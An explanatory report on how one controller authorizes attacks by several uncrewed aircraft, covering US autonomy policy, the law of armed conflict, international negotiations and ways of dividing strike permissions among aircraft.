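# Weapons authorization when one person controls several uncrewed aircraft

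## What is a weapons authorization, and why do several aircraft complicate it?

A weapons authorization is a human decision that permits a named aircraft or group of aircraft to attack within stated limits. For more than two decades, some air forces have given this permission to crews who fly the aircraft from a ground station. In a newer arrangement, one person permits attacks by several uncrewed aircraft at once, while the aircraft fly, search and coordinate largely by themselves. Uncrewed combat aircraft fired missiles in 2026. According to the July 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the American company Anduril describes its Altius drones as working in teams under a single operator.

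Armed forces publish little about how they word a weapons authorization or send it to an aircraft. Much of the public vocabulary is American. The United States was the first country to adopt a formal policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Gregory Allen's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

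### One aircraft and its crew

The simplest case is a single remotely piloted aircraft, such as the US Air Force's MQ-9 Reaper. A pilot flies it from the ground, and a sensor operator in the next seat steers the camera. Together they find a vehicle, follow it and identify it. Someone with the necessary authority then authorizes the attack. That person may well be outside the room, such as a commander or a soldier on the ground who can see the target. The pilot releases the weapon, and the pilot and sensor operator watch where it goes.

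Using a weapon involves five acts, each of which can go wrong on its own, though an onlooker would probably see a single decision made when the pilot pressed the trigger. Finding means detecting an object, following it and concluding what kind of thing it is. Selecting means choosing that object, out of those in view, as the one to attack. Permitting is the authorization itself. Releasing means launching the weapon. Watching covers everything the crew does afterwards, from checking the weapon's path (and stopping it, if that is still possible) to judging the result.

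Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, contains the nearest thing to an official list of these stages. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the first version in 2012, reproduced the 2023 text with his comments in *NOTEWORTHY*. The list covers what software may do in a weapon that the department still counts as semi-autonomous, a category that requires an operator to choose the targets. The list compares with the five acts as follows.

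| Act | Who does it with one remotely piloted aircraft | What the Directive lists for software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding | Pilot and sensor operator | Acquiring, tracking and identifying potential targets; cueing them to the operator |
| Selecting | Crew or commander | Prioritizing targets that the operator has already selected |
| Permitting | Commander or other person with the authority | Nothing |
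| Releasing | Pilot | Timing the shot; homing in on the selected target |
| Watching | Pilot and sensor operator | Nothing |

The list is open-ended, so "nothing" beside permitting does not amount to a ban, but the gap matters. The Directive defines autonomy by who selects and engages a target, and those definitions don't mention the permission that comes between the two. Elsewhere, the Directive distinguishes people who authorize the use of a weapon from those who direct its use and those who operate it, which fits the Reaper reasonably well. Selection and permission can happen at different times or involve different people. For example, a sensor operator can propose a truck as a target an hour before anyone permits an attack on it, and a commander can permit an attack on a building that a staff officer picked.

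With one crew, the distinction between these acts matters little, because the same few people see the same picture and the weapon is usually released soon after permission is given. When software finds the target and times the attack, the acts become separate. Someone may permit an attack at 10:00 that takes place at 10:20, with nobody looking at the target in between.

### When an authorization is valid

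The controller is the one person who authorizes attacks by the group. US policy texts mostly use "operator", which in the Directive means a person who operates a platform or weapon system. The terms differ because someone may operate a system without the authority to permit an attack with it.

Every authorization has a scope: which aircraft may attack, which target, with which weapons, in what area, during what period and on what conditions. "Aircraft A2 may release one weapon at this vehicle before 10:20, provided that the vehicle stays on the road" specifies most of these, while "Attack the convoy" specifies only the target, so a person or software must decide the rest.

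An authorization's validity is separate from its scope. A valid authorization comes from the right person, is still in force, and still matches the facts on which the controller based it. These tests are a way to organize the problem; no US document sets them out as a legal definition.

The right person is someone the chain of command entitles to give this permission. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines the chain of command as the properly designated succession of individuals through whom authority and control pass. A controller may have authority over attacks on vehicles but not on buildings, or may have handed over to a colleague five minutes ago. An order outside the controller's authority permits nothing, even if it reaches the aircraft without a technical fault.

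An authorization can end in more than one way. It can expire, which happens automatically at a set time unless someone renews it. The controller can revoke it, withdrawing it before that time. It can also be used up, as when permission to release one weapon ends once that weapon is released.

The most difficult test to apply is whether the permission still fits the facts. Suppose a controller permits an attack on a vehicle because soldiers are firing from it, and the soldiers then climb out and surrender. This changes the target status, meaning whether anyone may lawfully attack this person or object at this moment. The right person gave the permission, nobody has withdrawn it and it has not expired, but the reason for it is gone. A computer can check who gave the permission and whether it has expired. No message reports a change in the facts, however, so a person or sensor must observe the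 target to detect it. The Directive comes close to this test by requiring a weapon that cannot stay within its commander's intended limits to stop or obtain further operator input.

An attack can therefore be wrong in two ways. It may fall outside the scope of a valid authorization, as when A2 strikes the vehicle behind the one the controller named, or it may fall within the scope of an authorization that has lapsed.

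### What US policy counts as autonomous

Under the Directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. In an operator-supervised system, which is a kind of autonomous system, the operator can stop an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable, but the weapon can begin one without the operator's consent. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

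The two main definitions classify a weapon as autonomous based on what it *can* do, and as semi-autonomous based on what people *intend* it to do. Just Security's example is Anduril's Altius, which reportedly could carry out a whole mission by itself. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive explained that the operator still makes the final decision on each engagement, so users operate it as a semi-autonomous weapon even though it might count as autonomous on capability alone. Allen pointed out that how much a machine flies or navigates by itself does not affect its classification. A hypersonic missile does not count as an autonomous weapon in the US sense just because it adjusts its own flight path.

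Much then depends on what an operator may select at once. The 2012 text left "specific target group" undefined, and Scharre regards the definition added in 2023 as the most significant clarification in the new version. The term now means a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or flotilla of ships. It does not cover a general class of targets or a specific type, such as a model of tank.

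The drafters gave no reason in the text, but one is easy to supply. When an operator selects a particular formation of tanks, those tanks are already somewhere, in some number, with certain things near them, and the operator can weigh all of this before choosing. A model of tank is a description that fits every vehicle of that kind a sensor may detect, including vehicles nobody had seen when the operator chose. Someone who selects a type therefore leaves it to the machine to determine which objects are targets, how many there are, and what they are near. In the autonomous mode of the Israeli Harpy drone, for example, a person chooses a region and a stored library of enemy radars, but not the particular radar to attack. By Allen's account, the drone circles over the region for up to nine hours, waits for emissions that match the library, and attacks their source.

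Selecting a specific group of targets can be hard to distinguish from selecting targets by type. In Just Security's test case, a brigade launches a swarm at a particular tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The drones might be allowed to search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, if the group consists of those individual tanks wherever they go. But the drones would have to recognize each tank as one of the originals, and in practice they could easily end up attacking any tank of the right model in the right area, which is selection by type. The definition does not decide the case. The test of truth to the facts handles it better. The controller permitted an attack on a formation in a certain place, and that formation no longer exists, so the sound course is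 to ask the controller again.

The Directive's wording may change, because the June 2026 White House memorandum gave the department 90 days to update it. That period ended in early September, but no revised text appears to be public.

### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

Public debate mostly uses another pair of phrases, "in the loop" and "on the loop", where the loop is the cycle of finding, deciding and attacking. A human "in the loop" has to act before an attack can go ahead, whereas a human "on the loop" watches and can stop an attack that would otherwise proceed. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" with human-supervised ones and "out of the loop" with fully autonomous ones. Just Security describes the match as only a rough one.

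Allen wrote that the policy did not require a human in the decision cycle to authorize an engagement, and that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in it. According to Allen, two senior officers were mistaken about this. In 2021 an army colonel who set requirements for counter-drone systems said that policy imposed this requirement on him, and two months later the general in charge of Army Futures Command expressed a similar view.

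The joint targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April 2026 does use the phrase "human in the loop", but with another meaning. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the doctrine as describing current "human in the loop" systems as those in which a human initiates actions, and as envisioning systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor. Initiating an action is a looser requirement than selecting a target, because a person who launches a Harpy initiates an action without selecting a particular radar. A bill that three members of the House of Representatives introduced in July 2026 is looser still. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) quotes its requirement that lethal uses of such weapons be subject to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". On a plain reading,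 any one of these would satisfy the bill, although approval comes before an attack and oversight may mean only watching it.

"In the loop" and "on the loop" are useful shorthand for whether an attack waits for a person, but they leave out the scope of what that person authorized. A controller who pressed "approve" was in the loop whether he approved one missile at one truck or every weapon in the group until midnight. "On the loop" leaves out even more, because the controller may never have approved the particular attack and may only have failed to stop it. Whether his silence counts as permission depends on what he had authorized beforehand.

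### Four aircraft, three targets

An invented case illustrates the problem with groups. One controller supervises four aircraft, A1 to A4, each with two weapons. He intends to use one weapon on each of three targets, T1 to T3. He looks at a display that shows all three, concludes that each is a lawful target, and gives permission with one press. He has the authority to give it, and everything on the display is accurate at that moment.

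The group now carries eight weapons, two on each of four aircraft, and he has permitted the release of three, one at each of three targets. He has not specified which aircraft may attack which target. Each target could go to any of the four aircraft, which makes 64 combinations. Four of these are impossible because a single aircraft would need three weapons, so 60 fit the order. Worse, the software on each aircraft might apply the order to that aircraft alone. Every aircraft could then release one weapon at each of two targets, and the group would have fired all eight even though no aircraft had exceeded one weapon per target. The crew of a lone Reaper cannot make this error because no other aircraft is acting on the same order. One remedy is exclusive authority, under which only one aircraft at a time holds authority over a given target, but the aircraft then need a way to agree on which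 one holds it.

Suppose that a few minutes pass. People have come out of T2 with their hands up, and the controller has withdrawn his permission for T3. The aircraft might stand like this:

| Aircraft | Latest view of T2 | Withdrawal for T3 | Weapons left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Seconds old; shows the surrender | Received | 2 |
| A2 | Four minutes old; shows no surrender | Received | 1 |
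| A3 | None of its own | Not received | 2 |
| A4 | A copy of A2's image | Received | 1 |

The aircraft hold different information about T2. The permission to attack it no longer has a basis for any of the four aircraft, but only A1 has the evidence. A2 and A4 both hold the older picture, so a simple vote among the aircraft would favor it two to one. Their agreement adds no evidence, because both pictures come from a single observation. With one aircraft, the crew might also be working from an outdated image, but there would be only one image to doubt.

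The problem with T3 is that the withdrawal reached three aircraft but missed A3. When a controller withdraws a permission from one aircraft, the message either arrives or does not. With four aircraft there are 16 possible outcomes, and the whole group is in the same condition in only two of them, when all receive the message or none does. The controller's display may well show T3 as withdrawn, but A3 still has two weapons and a stored permission that appears valid.

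In the last column, A2 and A4 have each released a weapon, and both weapons struck T1, although the controller had intended only one to. If the ground station logged only the button press and the loss of T1, an investigator would find one human decision and two attacks, and could not tell which aircraft carried out the attack the controller had permitted. For a single Reaper, one log of the whole mission would be enough, because every release in it belongs to the same aircraft and crew. A group needs an engagement record for each aircraft, showing the authorization it held, the data it acted on, what it did and when. If the clocks on A2 and A4 disagree by more than the interval between the two releases, the records may not show which weapon was released first.

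## What do law and policy require of the authorization?

An engagement record can tie an attack to a controller's decision, but the controller may still have decided badly. The law of armed conflict governs that decision. Its rules on attacks predate armed drones and apply whether a person approves one strike or several.

### The duties of the person who decides

Deciding whether to attack involves more than identifying a target (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at combatants, civilians who are directly taking part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A farmhouse can become one while a mortar crew fires from it.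 Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and cancel an attack that turns out to break the rules.

The fullest treaty statement of these duties is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Britain is a party to the protocol, and the United States is not, though it accepts the three principles as binding. The article places the duties of verification, choice of weapons and proportionality on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A controller who permits an attack decides upon it, so he has these duties. So does the staff officer who planned the attack by choosing T1, T2 and T3 from last night's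 imagery.

People who share the duties do not each have to repeat all of the work. A controller may rely on a colleague's report that a building is empty, because he is legally judged on the information reasonably available to him at the time. If his own display shows people at the windows, he can no longer rely on the report.

The duties fall on people because the law does not address machines. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, puts the obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". The draft was provisional, but this part is hardly controversial, and the US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* takes the same position. A court can try a commander and an army can retrain or relieve him, but neither can hold a guidance computer to account. Proportionality also requires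 weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Software may count the people near a truck, but the value of destroying the truck depends on the commander's plan, and somebody has to answer for judging that it is worth those lives.

Software may still supply facts. The American manual separates the factual determinations a weapon may make, such as whether an object matches a stored signature, from the legal ones, which belong to people. In practice the two are harder to separate. A controller who approves an attack because a display labels a vehicle "military truck" is relying on an apparently factual label for most of the legal judgment about distinction. He therefore needs some idea of how often the label is wrong. The UN experts' draft asks states to ensure that operators understand a system's limitations and to counter automation bias, the tendency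 to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

### One attack or three?

In the invented case of four aircraft and three targets, the controller approved three strikes with one press. Whether that counts as one attack or three affects what he had to weigh beforehand. Additional Protocol I allows either reading, because it defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", in offence or defence, without specifying their size. A single rifle shot and a raid by twenty bombers both fit the definition.

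The case for counting the strikes as one attack rests on how armed forces plan. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the military advantage of an attack means the advantage of the attack "considered as a whole", rather than of isolated parts, and several other NATO members have made similar declarations. Suppose that T1, T2 and T3 are the only three bridges across a river, and that the controller expects one civilian death at each. Destroying one bridge achieves little, because the enemy will use another. It would be odd for the law to forbid each strike for that reason when all three together would close the river, which may well be proportionate to three expected deaths.

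One argument for counting three attacks is that the targets are in different places, with different people near them, and the attacker must verify each one. Article 51 of the Protocol also treats a bombardment as indiscriminate if it strikes clearly separate military objectives in a town as though they were one. Its drafters had area bombing in mind, and the article does not make every strike a separate attack, but it does limit when an attacker may treat several targets as one.

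A second example shows why the limits matter. Suppose that T1 is an air-defence radar in an open field, T2 a fuel truck on an empty road, and T3 a supply truck parked against an occupied house, where the controller expects a strike to kill four civilians. If he assesses the three strikes together, he weighs four deaths against a radar and two trucks, and he might find that acceptable. If he assesses T3 alone, he weighs the same deaths against one supply truck, which is much harder to defend. The combined assessment counts the radar's military value toward justifying the deaths at T3, although he could spare T3 and still destroy the radar.

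So neither reading is always the stricter one. Three separate assessments rule out the bridges, and a single assessment lets through the truck beside the house. The practical differences for the controller are these:

| What the controller must settle | If it is one attack | If it is three attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether each target is lawful | Check every target | Check every target |
| Expected civilian harm | The total for all three strikes | The harm at each target |
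| Military advantage | What the three strikes achieve together | What each strike achieves |
| One strike is called off | Reassess the other two, which may have lost their point | The other two stand |
| A fourth target appears | Reassess the whole | Assess the new target |

The first row matters most in practice. Even if the strikes count as a single attack, strong evidence that T1 is a military objective does not make T3 one.

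No court appears to have ruled on the question for a group of uncrewed aircraft. The most defensible approach is probably to count strikes together only where their value depends on one another, as with the bridges, and to weigh them separately otherwise. The duty of precautions supports this approach. Even if the strikes on the radar and the two trucks are one attack, a controller who can cancel the strike on T3 without losing anything on T1 or T2 should do so, because he would avoid four deaths by leaving one supply truck intact.

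Treating the bridges as one attack means that the controller's reason for each strike is that all three will happen. If he withdraws T3, or if the aircraft assigned to it crashes, the remaining two strikes may no longer be worth a life each, even though nobody has withdrawn them and nothing near T1 or T2 has changed. An authorization that rests on a combined advantage should therefore include a condition that links the strikes, which three independent permissions would lack.

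Both readings are harder to apply when the controller approves a description of targets, such as "any tank in this valley until noon", instead of a list. The approval then covers either one attack that lasts all morning against targets nobody has yet seen, or several attacks that the controller decided on before the relevant facts existed. Either way, he can meet his duties only if he can say in advance that every strike the approval allows would be lawful. He might be able to say that for twenty minutes over empty desert, but not for a day over a town. Limits on area and time therefore matter legally, because they keep the set of possible strikes small enough for a person to judge.

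### What Directive 3000.09 asks for

US policy does not require a human to approve every engagement. The belief that it does persists partly because official statements encourage it. When Bloomberg asked about the new targeting doctrine in June 2026, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself, according to the report carried by NDTV. That may accurately describe current practice, but the directive's requirement is looser, and the department can change its practice without changing the directive.

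The central sentence of Directive 3000.09 requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in a way that leaves the people who command or operate them "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive does not define "appropriate". A commander might exercise this judgment when picking a target, or earlier, when deciding to send an autonomous weapon into a certain area for a certain time. Reading the sentence as a requirement to approve each engagement would make little sense, because the rest of the directive sets out how the department may develop and field weapons that engage without further operator input.

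The provision closest to a scope limits engagements by time and place. Testing, training and doctrine must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will complete its engagements within the timeframe, geographic area and other relevant constraints that the commander and operator intend, and that it will otherwise stop or refer back to the operator. According to Scharre, the 2012 text limited only time, and with geography added, the department must bound any autonomous weapon it fields in both.

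However, the provision sets no numerical limits on area or time. The controller's intent sets the bounds, so the provision allows a search of two square kilometers until 10:20 or of two hundred until midnight. It also doesn't limit the number of aircraft or strikes that one person may authorize. A commander could set such a limit as an operational constraint but is not required to.

The 2023 version sets a softer standard of proof than the 2012 version. The earlier version required testing to "ensure" that weapons behaved as intended, while the later one requires it to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will. Under the new definition of failure, the aim is to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. This is realistic, since any weapon that fires could hit the wrong thing. But a level of risk that is acceptable for one aircraft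 may not be acceptable for a group. If each release had an independent 1 percent chance of hitting the wrong object, the chance of at least one such hit in eight releases would be nearly 8 percent.

On oversight, the directive asks for technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain, for controls that trained operators readily understand, and for clear feedback on the system's status. It also asks for clear procedures to switch functions on and off. Deactivation in this sense is blunter than revocation. A controller who switches off the attack function of all four aircraft has certainly stopped the strike on T3, but he has stopped the strikes on T1 and T2 as well. To withdraw T3 alone, he needs a system that can cancel one permission and leave the others standing, which the directive does not specifically require. (The 2012 version had a rule of its own for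 semi-autonomous weapons on aircraft that lose contact.)

Some systems also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. By default, any weapon with an autonomous mode needs this review, even if it also has a semi-autonomous mode. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment requires a new review.

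The directive exempts four categories:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at equipment, not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, again only against equipment;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment.

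The third exemption matters for groups because, as Scharre noticed, it lacks the condition about sudden or massed attacks that applies to the defense of crewed platforms. One aircraft in a group could therefore shoot at missiles or drones that threaten the other three while the controller only supervised, and the system would not need senior review. The controller would then be approving some attacks in advance while trying to watch for others that didn't require his approval.

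The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2023 wording, any one of the senior officials can request a waiver, whereas the earlier wording joined their names with "and".

The officials who conduct the review approve a type of weapon, perhaps years before anyone uses it. They cannot know who will be near T2 on a given morning, so their approval does not authorize any attack. An approved system can still carry out an attack that nobody validly permitted. A controller can also give valid permission to a system that never needed approval.

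### The revision that is overdue

American policy began to shift in 2026, first in doctrine. The military approved the April revision of its joint targeting doctrine (the official procedures for deciding what to fire at) without announcing it, and public knowledge of the revision comes mainly from Bloomberg reporters who read the document. A new chapter on the future suggests that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. An appendix keeps commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area, whatever automated tool they use.

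The passage on autonomous systems is easy to overread, since it describes a possible future and gives controllers no new powers. However, outsiders cannot check how the chapter fits with the rest of the publication, because the latest public edition dates from 2018.

NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of June 5 that set the 90-day deadline for a new Directive 3000.09, also ordered annual reviews after that to keep up with AI's changing capabilities, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Annual reviews would be a large change for a policy that went ten years before its last major update.

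Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona and Marine Corps veteran, objected a week later in a letter to the secretary of defense. He argued that 90 days left too little time to study how changes might endanger American troops and their allies, and that weaker safeguards risked friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that the United States could lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after an accident there, which would give an adversary a reason to cause one by deceiving a hastily fielded weapon. He asked six questions, including whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new Pentagon body, has staff dedicated to civilian harm, and requested answers by June 26.

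In his letter, Gallego names the protections he fears losing, including geographic limits and the ability to terminate. A person controlling several aircraft depends most on these provisions. But none of his questions is about how much one person may authorize at once, so a revision could answer all of them and leave that point unchanged from the 2023 text.

No revised directive was public by December 4, three months after the deadline, so the January 2023 version appears from public information to be still in force. A revision could have been approved quietly, as the targeting doctrine was, but the department released both earlier versions of the directive.

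### Limits in British, Red Cross and UN texts

Britain's position resembles the American one. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. As with the American directive, what the policy requires depends mostly on how "appropriate" is interpreted. People can supervise the system in real time or set its operating parameters beforehand. Under the 2022 wording, a British controller who fixed the area, period and kind of target for four aircraft could therefore comply without approving each strike. The government has also said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any.

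The International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a special role in promoting the Geneva Conventions, wants firmer rules. In 2021 it called on states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the type of target and on the duration, geographical scope and scale of use, partly so that people can exercise judgment over "a specific attack". That phrase counts against an authorization so broad that its holder has no specific attack in mind, but it leaves open whether three strikes are one attack or three.

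The UN experts' draft of December 2025 was more detailed than the American or British policy. It would prohibit the use of a lethal autonomous weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. It then lists measures that states "should" take, a weaker word than "must". They include keeping the weapon under a responsible chain of command and stopping it from significantly changing its own mission parameters without a human. For a group of aircraft, that would mean the software could not decide at 10:20 to give itself until 10:40. The limits compare as follows:

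| Limit on | US directive (2023) | Red Cross position (2021) | UN experts' draft (December 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | No general limit; some weapons escape senior review only if they attack equipment | No people; for example, only objects that are military by nature | Types of target; military objects only |
| Area | Whatever the commander and operator intend | Limits on geographical scope | A defined perimeter |
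| Duration | Whatever the commander and operator intend | Limits on duration | Limits on duration |
| Number of strikes | Not mentioned | Limits on scale of use | Limits on engagements the weapon undertakes by itself |

Only the draft from GGE on LAWS explicitly refers to the number of engagements, and it proposes no figure. It also covers only weapons that identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A controller who picks T1, T2 and T3 himself has selected the targets, so his aircraft would probably fall outside the draft, even if they later divided the targets among themselves. His duties would then come from the ordinary law on attacks. The draft would apply if he approved attacks on any tank in the valley, because setting a target's parameters does not exempt a weapon.

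The text changed after December. In September 2026 the experts adopted their final report by consensus, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. The Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the talks, put the number of states at 128 in a post quoted by The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). That consensus came after the United States and Russia forced out key safeguards, including a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post report relayed in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). The December draft therefore shows what states could provisionally accept then, but it is a poor guide to which limits will last.

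The report went to the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the meeting, three campaign groups asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol, in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The conference, which ended in Geneva on November 21, agreed to a weaker mandate. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that the experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that the states settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", and that most countries wanted binding rules while the United States and Russia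 opposed them.

The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that, in a General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations. Both views are fair, because states agreed to draft something after more than a decade of talks but adopted no limit on targets, area, duration or number of strikes. A controller who authorizes an attack still has the same international obligations as before the conference.

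## How is one person's authorization divided among the aircraft?

Law and policy give no figures for the area, period or number of strikes, so the controller's order has to set these limits. If the order is vague, a pilot can ask what it means or use common sense, but software applies whatever default its designers chose. Four aircraft that apply the same default to different information can carry out attacks that nobody meant to permit.

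### The fields of an authorization

In the invented case, A1 to A4 carry two weapons each, and the controller wants one weapon to strike each of three targets. Suppose that he treats each permission as a form with six fields. For T2, here a truck on a country road, he might fill them in like this:

| Field | Entry for T2 | What can happen if the field is blank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft | A2 | All four aircraft treat the permission as theirs |
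| Target | The truck marked T2 on the display | The software attacks another truck of the same kind |
| Number of weapons | One | A2 fires its second weapon at a truck that is already wrecked |
| Area | The road between the bridge and the village | A2 follows the truck into the village |
| Period | Until 10:20 | A2 attacks at noon because of what the controller saw at 10:00 |
| Conditions | No other vehicle within 100 meters | A2 attacks while a bus is passing the truck |

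The last column is based on reading a blank as "no limit". A designer could instead have the aircraft reject any order with a blank in it, just as secure computer systems usually refuse whatever nobody has expressly allowed. Rejection seems clearly better because it delays the controller by a few seconds, while an unlimited order may lead to deaths, but a controller in a hurry may well learn to type "any" to get past the form.

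A field can also be filled in but too vague. "Destroy T2" names the target and the purpose but doesn't limit the number of weapons, so A2 may keep firing until its software classifies the truck as destroyed. If the authorization specifies "one weapon", A2 has to request authorization again after a miss.

The target field raises a harder problem, because the controller may mean an object or a place. If the entry is the truck, A2 has to track it and hold fire if it loses sight of the truck. If the entry is the coordinates of a crossroads, A2 will strike the crossroads even if the truck has left. Coordinates suit a fixed target such as a bunker. US doctrine for crewed aircraft makes a similar distinction between "bomb on target", where the crew must find the target itself, and "bomb on coordinate", where they need only the location.

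A condition on an authorization works only if the aircraft can check it. "If it is safe to do so" leaves the whole judgment to the software. A camera can check for "no other vehicle within 100 meters," but only on the ground it can see, and a barn roof may hide a car. A2 can therefore establish only that it has *detected* no other vehicle. The controller should know about this limit, because he relied on the condition when he judged the risk to civilians.

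### Clearance in close air support

Armed forces gave orders of this kind long before drones flew in groups. In close air support, aircraft attack enemy forces near friendly troops, and a specially trained controller decides when each crew may release its weapons. Brady (2020), a US officer, gives an example based on a real case from Operation Inherent Resolve, the American-led campaign against Islamic State. The controller gives the crew the target (a column of vehicles near a set of coordinates), the weapons (single guided bombs, 30 seconds apart), the direction of attack and the distance to the nearest friendly troops. The message contains no period of validity. One is hardly necessary, because the controller tells the crew to expect clearance on the final approach, only moments before the release.

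Brady thinks such close control was inappropriate there. The nearest friendly troops were 40 kilometers away, and the people controlling the strike were hundreds of kilometers away, using a satellite radio. As his complaint illustrates, approving each release takes time and attention, and people who have to wait for approval will press for looser control.

US doctrine already provides for something looser. It has three types of control:

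- **Type 1.** The controller must see the target and must also watch the attacking aircraft, to judge where its weapon will land. According to a U.S. Marine Corps training text, the crew must have seen the target too, or a mark that indicates it, before he says "cleared hot". The text calls this the most restrictive type.
- **Type 2.** The controller still clears each attack separately but cannot meet all of the visual conditions, perhaps because the aircraft is too high or the target is behind a hill.
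- **Type 3.** The controller gives one clearance for several attacks, subject to restrictions such as an area, a period or a set of targets. He goes on monitoring and can still call off an attack.

A controller who permits strikes on T1, T2 and T3 with one press is giving something close to a Type 3 clearance. He fills in the fields beforehand, and the attacks then proceed without further permission. Such an order is therefore not new to air forces.

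The precedent is weaker when the aircraft receiving the order are uncrewed, because under Type 3 every attacking aircraft has a pilot aboard. If a bus stops beside the truck, the pilot can hold fire even if the controller didn't anticipate it. An uncrewed aircraft can do so only if a condition in the order or a rule in its software covers the case. Pilots also divide the targets among themselves by radio, and each has his own legal duties. The types of control were also developed to address a different problem, the danger of hitting friendly troops, so a strike can satisfy every condition of Type 1 and still kill people who have surrendered.

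Even for crewed aircraft, the doctrine needed more detail on several targets at once. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff replaced the 2009 edition of *Joint Publication 3-09.3*, which governs close air support, they added procedures for multiple targets to the standard briefing, along with a discussion of aborting an attack after launch.

### Four ways to divide the authority

The controller, or software acting on his order, can divide the three permitted strikes among four aircraft in several ways. He can assign each target to one aircraft, so that A1 may attack T1, A2 may attack T2, A3 may attack T3 and A4 may attack nothing. He can divide the territory, so that each aircraft may attack the listed targets in its own area. He can assign roles, so that A1 and A2 may fire while A3 and A4 only search. Or he can pool the permission, so that any of the four may use it.

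All of these methods can work while the aircraft are in contact, because the aircraft can report their actions to one another. The methods differ when contact fails. Suppose every aircraft has received the order and is then cut off from the other three and from the controller. Each order allows one weapon per target, but an aircraft can now count only its own releases. In the table below, an aircraft-target pair is one aircraft that holds authority over one target.

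| Method | Permitted pairs | Most releases in total | Most releases at one target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Named target per aircraft | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Area per aircraft, targets standing still in different areas | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Role per aircraft, two of which may fire | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Pool, one weapon per target | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Pool, no quota | 12 | 8 | 8 |

These figures come from counting, not from a trial. With the pool, each of four aircraft may attack any of three targets, which makes 12 pairs of aircraft and target, and the releases stop at eight only because the weapons run out. The controller wanted three releases, but without a quota, all eight weapons could strike T1 while T2 and T3 drove away.

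A quota for the whole group does not solve this. A limit of three releases in all requires a shared count, which an aircraft cannot keep up to date if it is cut off. The limit holds only if the controller divides it in advance, for example by giving one release each to A1, A2 and A3 and none to A4. Even then, all three weapons may hit the same target, since each of the three aircraft can choose any of three targets. If they choose at random, each target receives exactly one weapon in only six of 27 equally likely outcomes, or about 22 percent. Real aircraft would not choose at random and might do worse. If they run the same software and it ranks T1 as the most important target, all three will pick T1. The obvious remedy is named allocation, in which the controller tells each aircraft which target its one release is for.

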